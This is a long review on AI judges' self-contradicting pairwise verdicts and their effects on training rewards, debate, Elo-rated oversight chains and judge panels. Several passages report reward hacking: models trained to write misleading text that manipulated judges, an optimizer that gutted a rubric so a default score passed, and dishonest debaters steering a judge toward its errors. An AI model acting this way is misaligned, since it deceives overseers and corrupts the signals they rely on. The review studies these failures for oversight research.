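In a cycle of only three answers, the algorithm must pick a starting point arbitrarily. If it picks A, it deletes "C beats A" and gives A, B and C rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Win rates would have given all three the same reward, so the differences that cleaning introduces are arbitrary.

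Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences if a cycle is genuine. (Developers can also filter contradictory verdicts to retrain the judge itself, which is a separate use.)

### Tournament rewards

Several recent training methods reward answers for their results in a tournament. They are popular because a judge that scores similar answers one at a time often gives them nearly the same score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that training makes this worse, because a model's answers become more alike as it improves. This growing similarity also produces more closely matched pairs, on which pairwise judges contradict themselves most.

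Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to plan trips and compared tournament formats for ranking eight attempts per task. Training with a full round-robin, which takes 28 comparisons, led to an average win rate of 32.9% against reference answers. A knockout that first seeded the attempts reached 32.5% with 14 comparisons, and an unseeded double-elimination tournament, also with 14, reached 30.2%. As with the agent runs, the small gap between the knockout and the round-robin suggests that cycles did little damage, but with only 250 test tasks, even a difference of two points could be due to chance.

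In the main comparison, the agent trained with tournaments won 41.8% of the time, while one trained on separate scores won 16.4%. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the tournament judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas the scoring judge received only the final answer.

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because it tested the trained model on mathematics, science and coding problems with answers that a program can check. When all of a model's attempts at a training problem were right, or all were wrong, the model learned nothing from them in ordinary training. In those cases, an AI judge compared the attempts' reasoning. The average benchmark score was 46.3 without a judge, 51.3 when the judge scored each attempt separately and 53.5 when it compared every pair. A version that used less compute compared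 each new attempt with at most three others, fitted the Bradley–Terry model and scored 53.9.

Pairwise verdicts can therefore improve training even when the attempts are hard to tell apart. Neither study measured how often its judge produced cycles, so the results do not show how much more the models would have gained from a perfectly transitive judge.

The formula for turning results into rewards can make a contradiction look like a clear preference. Zhang and colleagues use only the final ranks, so among eight attempts the top-ranked always gets about +1.5 and the bottom-ranked about −1.5, however similar they are. Zhou and colleagues rescale the fitted strengths to run from 0 to 1, which also enlarges small differences. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) repeats the tournament with new random groups and adds up the points, which should reduce the effect of a lucky draw. In an even cycle, more repetitions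 would bring the answers' rewards closer to equal.

### Whether training finds the judge's mistakes

A judge's random errors tend to cancel out during training, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake the judge makes every time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured this by training small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained language models to get high scores from the small judges and used the stronger judge to grade the results.

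When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, the small judge's scores kept rising while the stronger judge's eventually fell. The same happened when the reward was an answer's win rate against the others in its group. The pairwise judge used for that reward had agreed with the stronger judge on 90% of test pairs before training began, so high accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent this.

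Models trained with judges that reasoned before judging scored well with the stronger judge too. But these models had learned to write misleading text that manipulated both judges and also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a practitioner's field report, describes a similar problem outside model training. An optimizer was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire rubric with placeholder text, and the judge stopped giving usable ratings. The surrounding software then recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything, which reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions. Wahi concludes that optimization finds an evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out.

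These cases involve consistent errors, which optimization is probably more likely to exploit than cycles. An answer that exploits a consistent bias beats nearly everything, so its average win rate is high, while the wins and losses of an answer in an evenly balanced cycle cancel out. A developer who reduces the cycle rate may therefore get a less noisy training signal and still train a model that exploits the judge. Researchers could test this by tracking both the judge's cycle rate and its agreement with a better judge throughout a training run, but no one appears to have published such a test.

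## What cycles mean for debate and other oversight by AI judges

Most oversight by AI judges does not depend on transitive verdicts. A judge that approves or rejects actions one at a time cannot produce a cycle, and a debate over two answers needs only one correct verdict. Cycles matter more when a judge chooses among many options, when researchers give each debater or overseer a single rating, and when debaters train against one another. A judge that misses a serious flaw is a bigger danger, because it can do so without contradicting itself.

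### The argument against AI overseers

The case for concern has three premises:

1. AI judges contradict themselves on hard comparisons.
2. Oversight consists of hard comparisons.
3. An overseer that cannot put its options in order cannot steer a model toward the better ones.

If all three hold, AI judges make unreliable overseers.

Judges do contradict themselves on hard comparisons, but in the tests described earlier they did so mostly by changing their verdict when the order of the two options was swapped, and much less often through cycles. A changed verdict shows that the judge has no consistent preference between those two options, while a cycle that appears in both orders shows consistent preferences that can't all fit into one ranking.

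Oversight is hard almost by definition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behavior even when people cannot judge that behavior efficiently. But a hard judgment is not always a comparison, and many oversight tasks involve only one output.

The claim about steering is too strong. To steer a model, an overseer only has to favor better options more often than worse ones. In the Terminal-Bench experiment described earlier, a judge that missed many successful runs still raised the share of tasks solved from 52.6% to 67.4%. If a judge's verdicts on ten proposals form a cycle among the top three, the developer can discard the other seven.

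The argument therefore works only for some tasks.

| Oversight task | What the judge must get right |
|---|---|
| Approving or rejecting one action | Where to draw the line |
| Debate over two fixed answers | One verdict |
| Debate in which the debaters choose their answers | The true answer against every alternative |
| Choosing the best of many proposals | The best proposal against every other |
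| Rating debaters or overseers by Elo | Nothing beyond each match, but the win rates must fit one strength per player |
| Training debaters against each other | Each match, without a cycle among debating styles |

### Approving or rejecting one action

A judge's approvals and rejections always fit a ranking, with everything it approved above everything it rejected, but they can still be badly wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks listed criteria such as budget, food and service, and the recommendation either met them all or broke one. When it broke one, the customer reviews always included the review that exposed the error.

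The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its answer, from no account to a detailed one that claimed to have verified every criterion. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the account, but some rejected more correct answers as the accounts grew more detailed. The most susceptible overseer's rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models, while the rates for two Claude Opus models barely changed.

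If 10 of every 1,000 actions were flawed, an overseer with a 96% false-alarm rate would reject about 950 sound actions along with the flawed ones. Developers would soon have to ignore it or switch it off. A test for cycles can't detect this fault, which lies in the overseer's threshold for rejecting actions. The experiment also provides little information about errors that the available evidence doesn't reveal.

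### How debate works and what its theory assumes

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. The debaters take turns arguing for their answers, and the judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

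Debate lets a judge decide questions it couldn't check in full by narrowing the dispute to a part it can check. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation of about a million steps gives a certain result. It states the value at the midpoint, and its opponent says whether the error comes before or after. They repeat this on the disputed half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it without following the rest of the calculation.

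*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the main theorem as saying that debate with optimal play can answer questions in PSPACE even if the judge is limited to polynomial time. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including some that seem to require exponentially many steps.

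The theorem assumes that the judge evaluates the end of the debate correctly. It does not assume that the judge can rank anything, and a yes-or-no question has too few answers to form a cycle, which requires at least three. Later theory has concentrated on the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that doubly-efficient debate limits how much computation the honest debater needs, and that prover-estimator debate addresses arguments that are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate.

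A judge with a low average error rate may still fail in a debate, because the debaters influence which step it has to check. If a judge misjudges 1% of steps, a dishonest debater can try to lead the dispute to one of them. Similarly, if a judge's criteria change from one comparison to the next, a debater can emphasize whichever criterion favors its side.

Order flips are a direct problem for debate. When exactly one of two answers is right, a judge that picks a different answer after the debaters swap places must be wrong in one of the two orders. If this happens in a quarter of debates, at least 12.5% of the judge's verdicts across both orders are wrong.

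### Debates with more than two possible answers

Cycles can affect debate when a question has several possible answers and the debaters choose which to defend. Suppose answer T is true, F and G are false, and after each debate the judge picks T over F, F over G, and G over T. Choosing an answer is then a game of rock, paper, scissors. If both debaters play as well as possible, each chooses among the three answers with equal probability and so defends the true one only a third of the time.

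Debate avoids this even without full transitivity if T beats every other answer, because both debaters should then choose T. Cycles among the false answers do no harm. With four answers, the judge could prefer F to G, G to H and H to F, and T would still be the only optimal choice as long as it beat all three.

Full transitivity would not be enough either. A judge that ranks F above G, G above T, and F above T is consistent, but it rewards both debaters for defending F.

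### What debate experiments have measured

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate with only one proposed answer. A model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so a program could check every label.

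The table shows how much adding the critic changed macro-F1. This measure averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
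| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

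The gain came mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, its approval rate for them was 7.3–10.0 percentage points lower. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most in training, because a model rewarded for flawed work learns to produce more of it.

Results with two opposing debaters vary with the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people 6.9 percentage points more accurate about claims concerning COVID-19, whereas advice from a single AI made them 1.3 points less accurate. After debates, AI judges given human profiles were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell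 from 85.3% to 78.9% in the same setting, though that fall could be due to chance.

None of these studies appears to report a cycle rate, and with one or two answers per question there would be no sets of three to check for cycles. They measure whether the judge reached the correct verdict, which is the right test for this kind of oversight.

### Rating overseers by Elo

Some researchers want to predict how well a judge will oversee models that don't exist yet. To do that they need a rating, which means assuming again that one number can describe each player.

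Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. In their version of debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Each model gets one Elo rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then plot these ratings against the models' Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a proxy for general ability. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge as debaters. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that a capable judge might still reach the right answer when facing more persuasive debaters. On another dataset, BoolQ, ability made little difference in either role.

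Engels and colleagues also use the fitted lines to estimate the chance of success in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. When the final model is 400 Elo points above the first overseer, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success for debate and 9–14% for their other three games.

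A chain of overseers can work without transitivity, because the first overseer never has to judge the last model. But the estimate assumes that a difference in ratings gives the win rate for any pair, which is a stronger condition than transitivity.

Elo ratings can mispredict oversight even though Guards never play each other. Suppose Guard 1 beats Houdini 1, Houdini 1 beats Guard 2, Guard 2 beats Houdini 2, and Houdini 2 beats Guard 1, each 70% of the time. These four players form a cycle although no three of them do, which is possible because some pairs never play. The best-fitting Elo ratings put all four players level and predict that each Guard wins half its games against either Houdini. But each Guard loses 70% of the time to one of the Houdinis. An adversary that could choose its strategy would play as that Houdini, and the developer would have overestimated the Guard's win rate by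 20 percentage points.

A full table of win rates is enough to look for this. If the Elo formula holds exactly, then for any two Guards and two Houdinis

ln odds(G1, H1) + ln odds(G2, H2) = ln odds(G1, H2) + ln odds(G2, H1)

where each term is the logarithm of the odds that the Guard wins. In the example, the left side is 1.69 and the right side is −1.69. No one appears to have published a count of such cycles for debate.

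### Training debaters against each other

Self-play trains a debater by having it argue against a copy of itself. If the judge's preferences among debating styles form a cycle, the debater can keep changing styles without improving. For example, a judge might prefer confident arguments to cautious ones, cautious arguments to long lists of evidence, and long lists to confident arguments. A debater trained only against its latest version could then cycle through all three styles, as in the improvement loop described earlier.

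Developers can reduce the risk by keeping old versions as opponents. A result that the mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 supports this approach. In finite games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' average play approaches an equilibrium if each player always chooses the best reply to the other's past moves.

Reaching the equilibrium stops the cycling, but with this judge the equilibrium is a mixture of three styles, and the proof doesn't guarantee that any of them is honest. A judge that rewarded the truth regardless of style would also remove the cycle, so the judge's accuracy is the better target.

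### When mistakes on close pairs are expensive

A defender of AI overseers can reply that cycles occur mainly among options of nearly equal quality, so it hardly matters which one the judge picks. The Bradley–Terry model gives this reply some support. If the gap in strength, d, measures how much better one option really is, the average loss from letting the judge choose between two options is

d / (1 + exp(d))

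The expected loss is the gap between the two options multiplied by the chance of a mistake. It is 0.05 for a gap of 0.1, because the options are so similar, and 0.14 for a gap of 3, because mistakes are so rare. It is largest, at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.3.

The calculation assumes that the judge's sense of closeness matches the real difference in value. Let the real difference be v. The average loss is then

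v / (1 + exp(d))

If the judge sees no difference, d is zero and the loss is v/2, which has no upper limit.

Suppose two research proposals each describe a test for a monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage. They look equally careful, but one takes its test cases from the data used to build the monitor, so a good score would mean very little. A judge that misses this flaw will rate the proposals about equally, and its verdicts may flip or form part of a cycle. If a developer assumes the contradiction means the proposals are equally good and picks one at random, there is an even chance of choosing the flawed test.

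Some judges miss the difference between sound and unsound research. Under the standard prompt in *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, correctly identified all the proposals that experts considered highly sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised the second figure to 55.6% but lowered the first to 74.4%.

### Judging AI safety proposals

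The most relevant test of newer models is the benchmark in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). It asks models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

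The people who labeled these pairs saw a clear difference between the two proposals in each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. If those scores are right, a judge that chooses correctly 60% of the time loses at least 0.8 points per choice on average, compared with at least 1.0 for choosing at random.

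TASTE measures accuracy and does not count cycles, but some of its results suggest that cycles are not the main problem. The researchers also had each model score proposals one at a time, which always produces a transitive ranking. Using this method, Fable 5 matched the experts on 58% of pairs, about the same as when it compared proposals directly.

They also recorded how far each model's stated probability moved when they swapped the two proposals, and when they simply asked again.

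| Model | Agreement with experts | Average change after swapping | Average change after asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 7 points | 5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 12 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 24 points | 19 points |

Across all 19 models, those whose verdicts changed less after a swap tended to agree more with the experts, though the correlation (−0.46) was barely statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 is the important exception. Its verdicts were nearly as steady as Fable 5's, but its agreement with the experts was no better than chance, so a developer who checked it only for contradictions would have found little wrong.

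Part of the gap between models and experts comes from a consistent difference in the weight they give to different qualities. Fable 5 usually chose the proposal it rated more important (a correlation of 0.75), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the experts' choices (0.23). Its novelty ratings correlated better with the experts' choices (0.36), though it seemed to give novelty little weight in its own (0.12).

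Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the experts on only 31% of pairs if it was shown the question and 47% if it was not. There were just 18 such pairs, too few to show that the model was worse than chance, but they are the closest to real use, in which a developer would ask for several proposals on one problem and let a judge choose.

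The benchmark's limits weaken its comparison of models with people. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The labels are also opinions, and the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only around ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. With more time, the researchers might have changed some labels. Still, the results show that a leading model can do little better than guess on pairs that look clear-cut to experts.

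### Checking a judge without an answer key

Developers can look for contradictions in a model's decisions even when experts disagree and nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea for models whose decisions people cannot grade. They choose a rule that any correct set of decisions must follow, then search for cases where the model breaks it.

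Researchers who checked AI models for inconsistent answers found them in three very different areas. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. In each case, the researchers could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing which. The chess result shows that even a model that plays better than any person can fail such a check.

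Transitivity is another rule of this kind, and it suits a judge of safety proposals because checking it requires no labels. But it is not a very sensitive test. If 2% of triples are cyclic, a developer who checks 50 separate triples has only a 64% chance of finding at least one cycle. Swapping the order of a pair takes one extra call and can show that the verdict depends on the order, which is a much more common fault.

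Neither check catches a judge that consistently overlooks the same flaw. A developer can test for this by planting the flaw, much as Fluri and colleagues added the felony. For example, the developer can copy a proposal P and remove only the control group to make P′. A competent judge should prefer P. If the judge can't tell them apart, it probably can't detect that kind of flaw in other proposals either.

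A planted flaw also lets the developer use transitivity to catch mistakes without having the judge compare P directly with P′, the flawed version. Suppose the judge prefers P′ to another proposal, Q, and prefers Q to P. Together, these verdicts imply that P′ is better than P, which the developer knows is false, so at least one of the verdicts is wrong. The method works only for flaws that the developer can think of, so it offers little protection against new kinds of mistakes.

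Developers also have to decide what happens after a failed check. In the system Wahi describes, mechanical rules can overrule an AI judge's approval, but the judge can never overrule their rejections. A consistency check could have the same authority. If the judge contradicted itself about an important decision, the system would withhold approval and pass the case to a person. A proposal that passed the consistency check would still have to pass every other check.

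## Whether several judges together are more consistent

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges into one. In the tests so far, panels contradicted themselves slightly less than their best member did. The gain is much smaller than it would be if the judges made independent mistakes, because different models tend to get the same items wrong. Some methods delete every cycle from a panel's verdicts, so only a comparison with known answers or human rankings, not a low cycle rate, can show that the verdicts improved.

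### Why a majority vote should help

Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more than half the time and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

Suppose three judges each get 10% of pairs wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If mistakes are equally likely on every pair, the share of cyclic triples falls from 9% to about 2.7%. With five judges, the share falls below 1%.

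Voting helps least on close pairs, where most cycles arise. If independent judges each err 40% of the time, the majority vote of three is wrong 35% of the time, and the share of cyclic triples only drops from 24% to 23%. Reducing the error rate to 10% would take about 40 such judges. Voting increases the error rate on pairs that most judges get wrong. If three judges each err 60% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 65% of the time.

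A panel can also do worse than its best member. If one judge errs 5% of the time and two others each err 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 5.6% of the time, even when their mistakes are independent.

### Consistent judges with a circular majority

Voting can create cycles as well as remove them. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applies Condorcet's paradox to the evaluation of AI agents. If three raters have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each rater is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

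If each of three judges is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%. The judges can hold 216 combinations of rankings, and a cycle arises only if they hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the reverse of those three, one each. Each case can happen in six ways. The chance rises toward about 8.8% as the number of judges grows.

Random rankings are close to the worst case, because real judges mostly agree on which answers are good. The chance of a cycle falls to 2.8% if each of three judges gives the right order half the time and a random order otherwise, and to 0.6% if each gives the right order 80% of the time.

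Agreement prevents these cycles whether or not the judges are right. Three copies of one consistent judge would never produce a circular majority and would be exactly as accurate as one copy. A developer who builds a panel from similar models may therefore see few cycles but gain little accuracy.

### How often judges share their mistakes

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always err on the same pairs. A standard formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would carry as much statistical information as n correlated ones:

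effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many judges join, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

How using several judges affects cycles depends on how the judges' errors are shared. In a simple model, three judges each err 10% of the time. They give a single shared verdict on a fraction ρ of pairs and judge the rest independently.

| Error correlation | Panel's error rate | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
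| 0 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.21 | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.39 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.56 | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

The correlations between 0 and 1 in the table come from real models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where the models disagreed.

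Kohli also ran the nine models as pairwise judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels. The panel chose correctly on 92.7% of pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 99.5%. A developer needs labels to find out which judge is best, so a panel can still be the safer choice when labels aren't available.

The strongest models may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges built from five small open models with a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21. The three panel models were each right on 91–93% of pairs from a newer version of RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.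 Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, while three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have reached about 98%.

Wrong labels could explain part of that correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of pairs, each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their recorded errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because judges that answer a mislabeled pair correctly are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but they report this check for the small judges, whose frequent mistakes would mask the effect.

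Shared errors also appear well beyond judging:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.
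- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them.

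Choosing judges from different companies doesn't prevent them from being correlated, since the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each came from two different companies. Mixing strong and weak models helps more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But that mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, less than the three strongest models alone, because the small judges were less accurate. On a set of safety comparisons, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

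There is still a case for drawing judges from different model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four open model families each favored answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing which families sat on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Giving each family equal weight should reduce this bias.

Kohli's nine judges all tended to favor the answer shown first. Voting does not remove this shared position bias if every judge sees the same order, so a developer should randomize the order separately for each judge or show each judge both orders.

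### Panels in the Sage test

Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three judges on Sage. The stronger panel combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The weaker panel combined Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how many of the 30 verdicts per question had to change to make the ranking consistent.

| Panel and answers | Average member | Best member | Panel |
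|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, easy | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Stronger, hard | 4.54 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Weaker, easy | 2.36 | 2.09 | 1.77 |
| Weaker, hard | 7.40 | 6.57 | 6.45 |

The panels needed 2–15% fewer changes than their best members and 13–25% fewer than their average members. The second comparison is fairer for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. On hard answers, where improvement would be most useful, the panels needed only 2–4% fewer changes than their best members, while using three times as many calls as a single judge.

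Even this improvement may not reflect better transitivity. After subtracting the changes that order flips force, the stronger panel's changes per question on hard answers fell from 0.33 to 0.22, while the weaker panel's rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Feng and colleagues do not appear to have measured whether the panels were more accurate.

Across seven sets of ratings, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that taking the median of several judges' ratings was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

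### Judges that discuss before they decide

Judges can also talk to one another before giving a verdict. Feng and colleagues tested this with ChatEval, a framework in which several copies of one model take on different roles and discuss the two answers. In this test, the roles were a critic, a psychologist and a scientist.

| Model and answers | Changes per question, no discussion | Changes per question, with discussion |
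|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, easy | 1.95 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3 4B, hard | 5.85 | 10.05 |
| Qwen3 30B, easy | 2.72 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 30B, hard | 9.78 | 8.40 |

Discussion made the judge less consistent in three of the four cases. The researchers also tried one round of discussion instead of two, replaced the psychologist with a member of the general public, and had the agents speak simultaneously instead of in turn. All three versions were still less consistent than the model without discussion.

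The exception, Qwen3 30B on hard answers, depends on an unusually poor baseline. Without discussion, it flipped on 65% of pairs, the same rate as when Feng and colleagues told it to give a verdict without an explanation. In the main Sage test, where it explained its verdicts, it needed only 6.44 changes per question, so it did worse with discussion than with the ordinary prompt.

Copies of one model probably make most of the same mistakes, and an agent that has read another's opinion no longer votes independently. If the order of the answers biases the first agent to give an opinion, the others may follow that opinion.

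These results provide little evidence about debate as an oversight method, because ChatEval's agents are themselves the judges and nobody assigns them opposing sides. In a debate, a separate judge hears the best case against each answer, which a group of like-minded agents may never make.

### Merging the verdicts and removing the cycles

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, combine a panel with the removal of cycles. They call the method PGED, for Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise, in the version published as *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026). It works in three steps:

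1. Merge all the judges' verdicts into one graph, in which each link from a winner to a loser has a weight that reflects the judges' votes.
2. Remove links until no cycle remains, using an approximate search for the smallest total weight.
3. Rank each answer by how many others it can reach through a chain of wins.

Suppose seven judges compare three answers. Three of them rank the answers A-B-C, two B-C-A and two C-A-B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. PGED removes the narrowest result, "C beats A", and ranks the answers A, B, C.

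If three judges are each consistent but their majority preferences form a cycle, every link must have won by two votes to one. All three weights are then equal, so the choice of which link to remove is arbitrary.

Hu and colleagues prove that PGED recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that each judge reverses any given link with the same probability, below one half, and that the judges err independently. For N judges and n answers with a strict true order, the guarantee is

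P(success) ≥ 1 − n(n − 1) × exp(−Nε²/2)

where ε is the gap between one half and the judge's error rate. With ten answers and judges who err 10% of the time, the bound stays below zero, and so promises nothing, until there are 57 judges. It reaches 95% with 94 judges. The real chance of success is higher than the bound, but three such judges would still get all 45 majority verdicts right only about 28% of the time.

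The theorem also gives no reason to prefer PGED to a plain vote. Under its assumptions, a large enough panel gets every majority verdict right, so there are no cycles for PGED to remove. The correlations measured by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues also suggest that real judges don't meet the theorem's independence assumption.

The experiments are better evidence. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2 72B write ten answers to each question, then used three small judges (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B) to choose one. They scored the chosen answers on five benchmarks, four of which have checkable answers.

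| How the answer was chosen | HumanEval (coding) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.9 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 7B alone | 67.2 | 52.7 |
| Mistral 7B alone, cycles removed | 68.7 | 53.6 |
| Three judges, most votes | 66.2 | 53.7 |
| Three judges, merged graph | 69.3 | 54.9 |
| Three judges, merged graph, cycles removed | 70.7 | 56.1 |

Merging the graphs of three judges raised average accuracy 2.1 points above that of Mistral, the best single judge, and removing the cycles added another 1.2 points. The second gain amounts to only two or three of HumanEval's 164 problems. Part of it may come from PGED's ranking rule, because all the answers in a cycle can reach the same set of others and so tie until the cycle is broken.

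Adding a third judge raised the average by almost one point, while adding a fourth raised it only from 56.1 to 56.4. Correlated errors would produce diminishing returns like these, but independent judges would also show them to some extent.

In another test, PGED ranked 30 models. Removing the cycles raised the rank correlation between its ranking and AlpacaEval's from 70.7% to 72.5%. AlpacaEval's ranking comes from an AI judge, so this result may partly show that PGED's judges came to resemble AlpacaEval's.

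### Giving reliable judges more weight

A simple vote counts a careless judge as much as a careful one. *Who can we trust?* proposes a way to weight judges without any human labels. Its method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k its own number, σ_k:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

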